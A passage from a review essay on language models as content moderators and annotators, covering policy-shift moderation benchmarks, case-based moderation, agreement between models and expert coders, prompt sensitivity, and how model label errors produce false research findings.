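### The same content under different policies

As with codebooks, a model can score well without using the policy if most posts would get the same label without it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test, PolicyShiftBench, that prevents this by keeping the image fixed and changing the policy. For instance, a photograph with nudity in a medical setting may pass under a medical education policy and fail under a family platform's policy. The test has 2,000 items based on 265 images, and nearly every image is acceptable in some items and not in others.

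Their Policy Shift Score uses pairs of items with the same image but opposite correct answers, and counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both items right. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer to both items, so its accuracy is 50% but its Policy Shift Score is zero. The table shows percentages averaged over two halves of the test.

| System | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
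|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a safety model | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | – |

GuardReasoner has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but hardly ever changes its answer correctly when the policy changes. Misreading the image could cause some errors on this test, but it can't be the main problem for a model that gets one item in a pair right and the other wrong.

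The researchers fine-tuned PolicyShiftGuard from a model with 7 billion weights that had scored 4.8 on policy shifts. For each image, they trained it on one policy that forbids the content and one that allows it, with a penalty unless its score for "violation" was clearly higher under the stricter policy. Without that penalty, F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9. On policies it had not trained on, PolicyShiftGuard's F1 was 67.0, below Gemini 3 Flash's 74.2, although PolicyShiftGuard still had the higher Policy Shift Score. Its advantage in F1 came from the policies most like those it had trained on.

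Policies also become harder to apply as they gain exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three versions of a policy. The policies averaged about 20 rules, and the model had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 systems, did so in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. This fell to 35.3% when some rules could waive or tighten others, and to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policies around invented concepts so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety rules.

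As with OpenAI's test, one mistake on any rule makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each of 20 independent rules right 97% of the time gets the whole answer right 54% of the time, and at 90% per rule, 12% of the time. The last drop also combines two difficulties, because the model loses its familiar vocabulary and has to work out an unfamiliar one. Even so, a specialist codebook with its own terms and cross-references is much like the hardest version of the test.

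### Updating the cases instead of the rules

A platform can also keep its policy in a library of decided cases, and change the labels in the library when the policy changes. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, tested this on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also called RedNote. Their system, CaseLaw, handles a post in four steps:

1. A model extracts the post's main claim, its topic and the original phrases that might break a rule.
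2. An embedding search finds the 16 most similar cases in the library.
3. Each case votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity differs from case to case.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough to vote, the post goes to a person.

The test data consisted of 50,000 posts labeled with four levels of risk for content that sets men and women against each other. A policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. The table shows recall averaged over the four levels, calculated from the published scores where the paper gives no average. The prompted and fine-tuned models both started from Qwen3.5-35B, and the fine-tuning used 40,000 posts.

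| Method | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Prompt with retrieved cases, old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| CaseLaw, with updated case labels | 83.9% | 82.8% |

For this narrow category and this mid-sized model, the fine-tuned version beat the one prompted with the policy by 27 points under the original policy. It was still well ahead after the policy changed, even though it was out of date. A frontier model might close much of that gap, but the researchers didn't include one in the comparison.

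CaseLaw's lead after the policy change is harder to interpret, because CaseLaw had updated labels and the fine-tuned model may have gone on applying the old policy. The change affected 20% of the posts. If the fine-tuned model had kept giving its old answers, it would have been right on about 80% of the 76.6% of posts it used to get right, or 61% of all posts, plus a few where an old error happened to match the new label. Its actual score of 65.6% is close to that. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier retrained on the same updated labels. CaseLaw's main advantage would then be that it needs no retraining, though people would still have to relabel the cases.

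Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested how much adding similar past decisions to a prompt improves on the rules alone. They used two models, Jev and Laya, that read ordinary text and return a choice with a probability instead of prose. On a dataset of sentences sorted by Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies, Jev chose the correct outcome 29.4% of the time with the rules alone and 51.6% when the prompt also included the five most similar past decisions. On Reddit comments, where each community has its own rules, Jev gained 12 points in the six largest communities and 5 points on the standard test set. Laya improved by 9 points on the Facebook data, from a very low base, and by almost nothing on Reddit.

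With the past decisions but no written rules, Jev scored 50.9% on the Facebook data. It scored 52.5% when the researchers also replaced the policies' names with arbitrary codes, so the names did not help once the model had relevant cases. The Reddit test is difficult even for larger models. Always answering that a comment breaks no rule scores 50%, while GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% at high reasoning effort, or 57.7% with the most useful additional context.

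### When the deciding fact is outside the text

Some policies depend on facts that a post doesn't contain. For example, people sometimes reclaim a slur for their own group, using it as a sign of pride or friendship. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether models can tell reclaimed from hostile uses. Members of the affected communities had labelled the 300 test posts, each of which contained one of three slurs. The eight models were mostly from 2024 and included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and several dedicated moderation models.

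Agreement with the community's majority label was poor, with Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, and only two systems were more accurate than a rule that always answers "reclaimed". WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every model did worse than chance.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This improved F1 for some models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but lowered it for Llama 3. The models' explanations changed more consistently than their decisions. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", appeared throughout the explanations, and terms from the definition of reclaimed use appeared even in explanations of why a post was derogatory.

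ShieldGemma, which gives a probability that a text breaks the policy, improved most when the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is allowed. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this to a general drop in the probabilities it gives, which also makes it more likely to miss real abuse. But the average drop was larger for reclaimed uses (0.13) than for derogatory ones (0.06), so the added sentence may have helped it distinguish them a little.

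The annotators had an advantage because their question told them to assume that the author belonged to the group. The same words can be friendly from one person and hostile from another, and a short post often doesn't show whether its author is a member. A model would need the surrounding conversation or information about the author, which a more precise definition of "reclaimed" can't provide.

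## Do models agree with experts as often as experts agree with each other?

An accuracy of 70% against human labels could be poor or excellent, depending on how often experts agree with each other. If two experts gave the same label to 72% of the texts, a model at 70% would be close to the limit. Two research teams have asked whether language models can do the work of human coders. One concluded that models fall short of experts, and the other that models and people are equivalent, but their measurements differ less than their conclusions do.

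### Expert labels as the target

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose five datasets from finance, law and biomedicine that had expert labels and full written guidelines. They drew 200 items from each, put the guideline and one item in a prompt, and asked for a label. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o answered directly. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoned at length about each item before answering. The table shows accuracy.

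| Dataset | What the label describes | Labels | Four direct-answer models | Better reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFinD | Relation between two names in a financial document | 22 | 59.0–67.5% | 73.0% |
| FOMC | Stance of a sentence on US monetary policy | 3 | 63.0–71.5% | 74.0% |
| CUAD | Type of clause in a contract | 32 | 83.5–86.5% | 87.0% |
| FoDS | Function of a paragraph in a court decision | 7 | 43.0–47.0% | 46.5% |
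| CODA-19 | Role of a passage in a Covid-19 paper's abstract | 5 | 63.5–79.5% | 84.5% |

The direct-answer models averaged between 64.2% and 68.7% across the five datasets. They did best on CUAD, which has the most categories. Its clause types, such as "non-compete" and "source code escrow", are standard terms in contract law, so the models' label priors probably matched the guideline.

FoDS has only seven categories: facts, procedural history, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion and decree. The guideline defines each in a sentence and tells the annotator to pick the most appropriate. A paragraph that states a legal rule, applies it and reaches a conclusion fits three of them, and the guideline doesn't specify which takes precedence. The models may have misread the decisions, or the legal professionals who labelled them may have shared an unwritten convention.

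Some conventions in the FOMC guideline contradict ordinary economics. It classes an increase in bank reserves as "hawkish", a sign of tighter policy, although central banks usually add reserves when they are easing. A model that relied on general knowledge of central banking would give the opposite label.

Extra computation helped little. When Tseng and colleagues asked the direct-answer models to think step by step, all four did worse on average, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Taking the majority of five step-by-step answers improved GPT-4o by 0.7 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.2. The reasoning models averaged 72.0% and 72.9%, but in 20 comparisons with the other models' best results, they were significantly better only twice, both times against step-by-step answers.

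Those comparisons were hard to win because each dataset's comparison was with whichever of the four other models had scored highest on the same 200 items, and some of that lead is luck. The reported significance levels also suggest that, for a typical pair of models, one was right and the other wrong on about 15% of the items. At that rate, a test needs about 470 items for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, and Kim and colleagues later found that it did help on biomedical annotation.

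Discussion between models worked better. Three models labelled each item separately. If they disagreed, each read the others' labels and reasons and labelled the item again, for up to two rounds. Accuracy rose on all five datasets, and the models agreed almost perfectly by the end. But when one model had started with the right label, they often settled on a wrong one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, whether right or wrong, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

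Tseng and colleagues concluded that models cannot directly replace expert annotators, but they didn't have any new experts label the 1,000 items. They argued that crowd workers lack the knowledge, and that it would be unfair to compare new recruits with the highly selected original annotators. The standard for models was therefore 100% agreement with the original labels. An individual expert would be unlikely to reach that, because a group had agreed on each label. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and the prompts contained no demonstrations.

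### Models as extra coders

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, by Nakamura, Tan and Yean, instead treats people and models as coders of equal standing. It repeats 14 yes-or-no labelling tasks from published political science, 13 of them from leading journals. The authors added the other, on climate change as a security issue, because they expected the concept to be rare in training text. For each task, the three authors, all PhD students, labelled 100 random texts without discussing them. Thirteen models, from Mistral-7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), labelled the same texts with the same codebook. The table shows how well the three people agreed on six of the tasks.

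| What the coders looked for | Agreement between two people | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning in candidates' messages | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy in World Bank loan conditions | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Climate change as a security issue in UN speeches | 87.3% | 0.43 |
| Western dysfunction in Chinese state media | 88.7% | 0.39 |
| An adversary's domestic politics in US crisis memos | 64.0% | 0.27 |
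| Emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches | 53.3% | −0.02 |

Some of the low alphas come from rare categories. In four of the 14 tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes", and with 100 texts, one changed label can change alpha a lot. But agreement on some tasks was poor by any measure. On emotive rhetoric, the coders agreed about half the time, which is what random guessing would produce.

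On the seven tasks with a human alpha above 0.4, people's agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral-7B had an average agreement with people between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 0.28 with each other and the same models averaged 0.29 to 0.44 with people. Nakamura and colleagues call this observational equivalence, although the weakest of these 12 models was 0.14 below people on the first seven tasks.

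They also hired 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task. On the same texts, the crowd workers agreed with the three authors less than the models did, with an average alpha of 0.20 compared with 0.33 for the models.

Tseng and colleagues' scores look quite different from these, partly because they are raw accuracies. If the seven FoDS labels were equally common, guessing would be right 14% of the time, and an accuracy of 47% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.38. The same conversion on all five datasets gives the four direct-answer models average kappas of 0.56 to 0.63, or somewhat less if some labels are more common than others. These kappas are similar to those in the political-science tasks. Tseng and colleagues also used a perfect score as their benchmark, whereas Nakamura and colleagues compared their models with people.

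The second standard is less demanding than it may appear. Suppose each text has one right answer out of two, a person finds it with probability h, a model finds it with probability m, and their mistakes are independent. They give the same label with probability

agreement = m × h + (1 − m) × (1 − h)

If each person labels 80% of texts correctly (h = 0.8), two people agree on 68% of texts, and so do a person and a model with the same accuracy. A model that never makes a mistake agrees with a person on 80%. A model that matches the human agreement rate is therefore about as accurate as one of these coders. A model that makes fewer random mistakes than the coders can agree with them more often than they agree with each other, as happened on the less reliable tasks.

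Matching human agreement may be a low standard if the people are unreliable. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to require an alpha of at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Of the 14 tasks, one passes the higher threshold and two more pass the lower one.

### Shared ambiguity or shared mistakes

Models and people had trouble with the same texts. On the more reliable tasks, a model matched one person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. The models also disagreed with each other more on the texts that people disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules rather than from faults particular to models.

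They looked for properties that make a text ambiguous, such as length, rare words, hedging, negation, unclear pronouns and typing errors. Only length was reliably associated with disagreement between people, and none reliably predicted disagreement between models. Their explanation is that a text is ambiguous relative to a particular rule. For instance, when a minister thanks a colleague for an effective campaign, the words are clear, but the codebook for emotive rhetoric has no rule on whether routine courtesy counts.

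Models and untrained coders may also find the same texts difficult because both apply the everyday meaning of a category where the codebook requires something narrower. They would then agree with each other and both be wrong, even on a text that a trained coder might find easy. Some evidence suggests that models are closer to lay readers than to specialists. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 tasks in 2025 and found that the models' judgements correlated more with non-experts' than with experts'.

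Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their coders had no training or pilot round, and that a trained team would probably agree more often. They left those steps out because discussion would have given the coders information that the models didn't have. They also checked their own labels against two outside sources.

Three of the studies had original human labels for the same concept, and there the authors disagreed with the original annotators no more than they disagreed with each other. Five specialists with doctorates, two working on climate security and three on fiscal policy, also labelled 20 texts each. On the ten texts per study that the models disagreed about least, the specialists' agreement was 93% with each other and 90% with both the authors and the models. On the ten that the models disagreed about most, these figures fell to 60% and 56%. So expertise didn't settle the difficult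 texts, but this rests on 40 texts from two studies, and some of the specialists' disagreements may reflect different understandings of the concept that a team would normally settle in training.

The wording of the codebooks may also have suited models, because GPT-5.5 drafted them from the published articles and was also one of the coders. The authors checked the drafts. Each definition and rule was limited to ten words, which leaves a lot undecided. For example, the rule for climate security lists "existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction" as a borderline case but doesn't give it a label.

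A reply repeated the test with three codebooks that researchers had written for human coders. One sorts sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither. The six original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 with each other, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached about 0.44 with them. Another codebook asks whether a manifesto sentence is nostalgic. The four original coders reached 0.56 with each other, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with them and Gemma 3-27B reached 0.57.

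The third was the 12-category BFRS codebook on violence in Pakistan, in the version that Halterman and Keith had adapted for models. GPT-5.5 agreed with the original labels at an alpha of 0.64 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.67, while the three authors averaged 0.46. This is the best evidence in the study that current models can apply an expert's categories, because the models matched the original coders, who worked under their own project's conventions, better than three careful readers of the same codebook did.

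The sample was only 100 texts, each with a single original label. The dataset has been in circulation for over a decade, so the models may have seen some of it in pretraining. An alpha of 0.67 also leaves plenty of disagreement with the original labels, and nobody knows how often a second trained BFRS coder would have disagreed with them on these texts.

### Comparisons with trained annotators

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, included the step that Nakamura and colleagues left out. They had ten professional annotators all label about 50 items per task, answered their questions and rewrote the guidelines. Five annotators then independently labelled each of 1,500 items. The study covered seven tasks, some with images. On average, people scored 88.9%, a plainly prompted model 59.9%, and the researchers' own system 74.7%. The models were DeepSeek-V3.1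 for text and a Qwen model for images. In the researchers' system, three copies of the model proposed labels and a fourth decided between them. The system had also extracted rules from its errors on 200 labelled items.

Much of the 29-point gap comes from images and from marking medical terms, where the plain model scored 16%. The table covers the three tasks that sort texts into categories. The last three columns give Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for groups of annotators, first for the five annotators alone and then with each model added separately as a sixth.

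| Task | Categories | People | Plain prompt | Full system | Kappa, people only | Plus plain prompt | Plus full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease privacy | 2 | 93.9% | 91.8% | 93.5% | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Billing scenarios | 31 | 94.7% | 79.8% | 92.6% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Social text | 15 | 76.8% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The percentages favour people because of how Ke and colleagues scored the labels. A model's label counted as correct if at least two of the five annotators had chosen it. An annotator's label needed a match from only one of the other four, because the annotator's own vote counted as one of the two. If 60% of annotators would choose one label for a text, 20% a second and 20% a third, the annotators would score 82% on such texts by their rule. A sixth annotator from the same pool would score only 65% by the models' rule.

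Kappa treats every coder alike. Adding the full system as a coder left kappa about the same or slightly higher on all three text tasks, while adding the plainly prompted model lowered it on all three. The drop looks small because 10 of the 15 pairs among five annotators and the model consist of two people. On the social texts, kappa fell from 0.45 to 0.42, which means the model's kappa with individual annotators averaged roughly 0.36. The full system, which had learned from 200 labelled items, was roughly as good as a trained annotator, and the plainly prompted model was worse.

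*AltRA-Test* (2026) turns this comparison into a statistical rule. A model can replace a human annotator only if agreement among all the annotations is no more than a set margin below agreement among the people. The test doesn't need a correct label, and it doesn't penalise a model for missing the majority label on texts where individual people miss it too.

Comparing a model with a majority or average label favors the model, which is the opposite of the bias in Ke and colleagues' scoring. In the example where each person is right 80% of the time, the majority of three people is right 90% of the time. A model as accurate as one person then agrees with the majority on 74% of texts, while two people agree with each other on only 68%. Nakamura and colleagues found that using the majority label raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average.

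*What Users Cannot See* (2026), on judging emotional support from chatbots, warns against directly comparing models' agreement with averaged expert ratings to experts' agreement with each other. Two experts agreed at a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on whether it reframed the problem, and 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view. Two models scored between 0.63 and 0.72 against the experts' average rating on all three. Their scores of 0.63 and 0.65 on endorsement don't show that they outperformed the experts, because averaging had already removed some of each expert's individual error.

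In most comparisons, models have agreed with individual annotators about as often as annotators agreed with each other. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), people and models recorded what research papers report about their annotators. Two people gave the same answer 79.2% of the time, and the best model reached 79.9%. People agreed least on categories that needed interpretation, such as the annotators' expertise. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts labelled 25 records of AI agents doing research. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels and with a model on 95.7% after the researchers improved its prompt.

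Averages can hide categories where models fail completely. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduces a replacement test, which leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others as well as that person did. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed the test for colour features, such as the number of colours, but struggled with shape features, such as whether the border was irregular. On LGBTeen, a dataset with ten qualities to judge, all the models passed for one quality and all failed for four, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

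Finer scales can also reverse a result. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which rates a language model's answers, a model used as an annotator reached a kappa of 0.76 with a human on a yes-or-no judgement, while two humans reached 0.68. On the five-level scale, the model scored 0.42, while two humans scored 0.54 according to one passage of the paper and 0.45 according to another. The researchers report that the model systematically missed distinctions that the human annotators made, and they replaced it with a person. Nearly all of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks were yes-or-no, so their main result may not hold for codebooks with many neighbouring categories, though the BFRS check is encouraging.

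### Who decides which label is right?

If disagreement comes from gaps in the codebook, filling the gaps should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on the US crisis memos, where coders had to separate an adversary's politics from military matters. One author wrote a fuller codebook with clearer inclusion rules, guidance for memos that mix the two, and four example passages. The three people then relabelled the same 100 texts, and the alpha between them rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the three people. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than they had with the original codebook, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex.

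The people may have improved partly through practice, since they had seen the texts before and one of them had written the new rules. The crowd workers are a cleaner check because different workers used the old and new codebooks on the same 20 texts. Alpha among them rose from 0.05 to 0.36, but their agreement with the authors rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance. The new codebook clearly made the workers more consistent with each other, but it's less clear that it brought their labels closer to the authors'.

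Gaps in annotation guidelines can make both human and model labels unusable. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes a project on labeling evaluative language where agreement was too low to train a classifier on either set of labels. The guidelines didn't specify whether to mark implied evaluations as well as explicit ones, so the researchers couldn't tell what each annotator had been responding to.

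Nakamura and colleagues conclude more broadly that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence when people and models differ. This is reasonable when the codebook settles the case, because anyone can then check who applied the rule correctly, and when the human is an untrained coder who knows only what the codebook contains. It is less convincing when the human is the researcher whose concept the codebook describes. In He and colleagues' tutoring project, only the experts could decide the cases that the rules left open.

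Several models may agree on a reading that experts would reject, so agreement between models can't replace expert judgment. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 sort a programmer's instructions to a coding agent into categories, then used their disagreements to clarify the category boundaries in the codebook. The two models reached a kappa of 0.81 on instructions that had played no part in the revision. That shows that two models can apply the codebook consistently, but not that a person would choose the same categories. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models' written assessments of cancer research overlapped with individual experts' as much as the experts' overlapped with each other. But the models' assessments resembled one another more than they resembled the experts', partly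 because the models wrote longer answers.

The climate-security task shows how much a codebook's author has to decide. In Arias's 2022 study, a speech treats climate change as a security issue if it uses the language of existential threat and indicates that the UN Security Council has authority over the matter. A speaker for the Maldives warned that global warming threatens "the very survival of our people" but didn't mention the Security Council, and the three coders disagreed about the passage. One of them then read the literature on the concept and wrote a new codebook, which requires only an existential threat that calls for urgent action, with or without the Security Council. The team applied it to 200 random passages and still found 24 that a reasonable coder could label either way, so their later analysis gives a range of possible results.

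Another UN speech calls for urgent action on challenges "from climate change to refugees to war and violence". Nakamura and colleagues call it ambiguous under Arias's definition, since the speaker may only be listing climate change next to war without linking the two. Their new codebook gives the same passage as an example of a clear "yes". A model that follows the new codebook will disagree with a specialist who prefers the stricter definition, even though neither has misread the speech.

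## Can research conclusions rest on labels obtained this way?

Researchers usually use labels to answer a broader question. For example, a political scientist who has a model mark speeches as emotive usually wants to know what share of all speeches are emotive, or whether one party gives more of them than another. Labeling errors affect these answers less if they cancel out than if they mostly go in the same direction. It also matters whether another researcher using an equally reasonable prompt or model would have reached the same answer.

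### Order, wording, repetition and model

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights, using prompts that contained four labelled film reviews in every possible order. Depending on the order, accuracy could be 54.3%, close to guessing, or 93.4%. The model was biased towards labels that appeared often in the prompt and labels near its end. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It was also biased towards label names that are common in ordinary text, choosing "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a dataset where the two were equally common.

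Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by replacing the review with a meaningless text such as "N/A". With one prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when an unbiased model would give 50%. To correct for the bias, they divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". A review that scores 60% positive and 40% negative gets 0.60/0.618 ≈ 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 ≈ 1.05 for negative, so its label changes to negative. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. But it assumes that a meaningless text should get every label equally often, which suits a balanced set of reviews better than a codebook with a category that covers 1% of the texts.

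An order of demonstrations that worked well for one model could work badly for another. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe an order that gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. When they ranked all 24 orders of four demonstrations by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

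Order matters much less in recent models, at least on familiar tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, and GPT-5-nano, on topic classification, knowledge questions and mathematics. They used ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 points across sets, so reordering the same examples changed accuracy nearly as much as replacing them. GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than most of the open models. On classification, trying 16 to 32 orders on a separate labelled sample was enough to find one within 2% of the best order's accuracy. However, when the researchers moved a good order between two mathematics datasets, it did no better than a random order.

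Accuracy can also change by two percentage points while many more than 2% of the labels change, as happened when He and colleagues reversed the order of a codebook's entries.

Rewording a prompt can matter more than reordering it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares several versions of an annotation prompt with the same meaning. Replacing words with synonyms moved the annotations by about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and the version with restructured clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 points. Researchers can run several wordings to check for this sensitivity, but agreement between them does not establish accuracy. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that the two are separate properties, so a model may give a text the same wrong label under every wording.

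*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports more detailed measurements on the same 14 political-science tasks on which Nakamura and colleagues compared models with people. It tests 64 versions of each prompt, made by including or leaving out six components, such as the definition, the classification rules and the role the model should play. Seven open models with 7 to 27 billion weights labelled every text with every version. On the more reliable tasks, GPT-OSS-20B gave different labels under two randomly chosen versions for about 4% of the texts that people agreed on and 17% of those they disagreed on. For Mistral-7B the figures were 19% and 17%, so its instability did not indicate which texts were difficult. Of the six components, explicit classification rules most improved the models' agreement with people, but only by about 3 points.

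Nakamura and colleagues also had the same seven models label each text ten times with an identical prompt. The models sampled each answer in proportion to its probability, so a nearly undecided model would sometimes answer differently. The table shows the share of texts whose label changed at least once.

| Model | Texts that people agreed on | Texts that people disagreed on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
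| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

A researcher can remove most of this variation by making the model always give its most likely answer. A borderline text then gets the same label every time, even if the model was close to choosing the other one.

Changing the model had a larger effect than repeating the run usually did. On the more reliable tasks, two models picked at random from the study's 13 gave different labels to about 8% of the texts that people agreed on and 25% of the others.

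### How label errors become false findings

Label errors do the most damage when error rates differ between the groups a researcher wants to compare. Suppose that 20% of the sentences in each of two parties' manifestos take a right-wing economic position. A model correctly identifies 90% of these sentences for both parties, but it also wrongly labels 5% of the first party's other sentences as right-wing and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second party mentions markets more often in order to criticise them. The model therefore labels 22% of the first party's sentences as right-wing and 26% of the second's. With 1,000 sentences from each party, this difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the true shares are equal and the model labels 92% of sentences correctly. Labelling more sentences makes the false result look stronger, because it shrinks the margin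 of error without reducing the bias.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, including stance, hate speech and manifesto topics, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels with five to seven prompts per task. The models ranged from 1 billion weights to GPT-4o. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos or tweets with and without the word "Trump". For each hypothesis they fitted

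log odds of the label = α + βx

where x is 1 for texts in one group and 0 for texts in the other. They did this once with the human labels and once with a model's labels, and took the human result as the truth.

Among hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, the false positive rate is the share where the model's labels show one. Among hypotheses where the human labels do show a significant difference, the missed effect rate is the share where the model's labels show none, and the reversed effect rate is the share where they show a significant difference in the opposite direction. The overall risk is the sum of the three rates divided by two, which gives the two kinds of hypothesis equal weight.

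| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The larger models missed fewer effects, but GPT-4o had the same false-positive rate as a model with 1 billion weights. Random labels produced far fewer false positives than any model, because random errors fall equally on both groups. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant result in the right direction, the estimated difference was off by about 40% on average.

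The risk varied widely by task, from as low as 5% for some models on detecting humour to over 65% for some on political ideology, factual accuracy, framing and a list of 46 manifesto topics. Of these tasks, the manifesto list is the most similar to the expert codebooks that Halterman and Keith tested. On one task, even some labels with a weighted F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion about half the time.

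By trying different models and prompts, a researcher could nearly always produce a false positive or hide a real difference. At least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Among the real differences, at least one combination hid 98.1% and at least one reversed 68.3%. Much of this follows from the number of attempts. Eighteen models and five prompts give 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests with a 5% error rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. Even with only the seven best models, a false positive was possible for about 70% of the hypotheses. The 26% rate for a single combination of GPT-4o and a prompt is more troubling, because it applies to researchers who make one reasonable choice and report it honestly.

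The 31% is hard to interpret because human labels are a sample too, and a result close to the 5% threshold can cross it when a few labels change. False positives were most common, at nearly 70%, where the human labels gave a result just short of significance. Labels from a second team of human coders would also have moved the result across the threshold in some comparisons, but Baumann and colleagues compared the models only with random baselines. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the 31% is specific to models. The models they tested also predate those of 2026.

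Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often model labels led to wrong conclusions about it. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because they had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. Most of the tasks with a measured alpha then had an alpha of exactly 1, so agreement varied little and a link would have been hard to detect.

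A small number of human labels protected against false positives better than a large number of model labels. The false-positive rate was about 10% with 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model, and 30 to 38% when researchers used uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts. A hundred labels are too few to detect most real differences, but their errors don't favour one group. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20%.

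Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers limit deliberate manipulation by committing to a model, a prompt and an analysis in advance and reporting every combination they try. A stricter rule would be to fix the prompt and run the final analysis on a model released afterwards, since nobody could have chosen the prompt to suit that model.

### Correcting the estimate with a hand-coded sample

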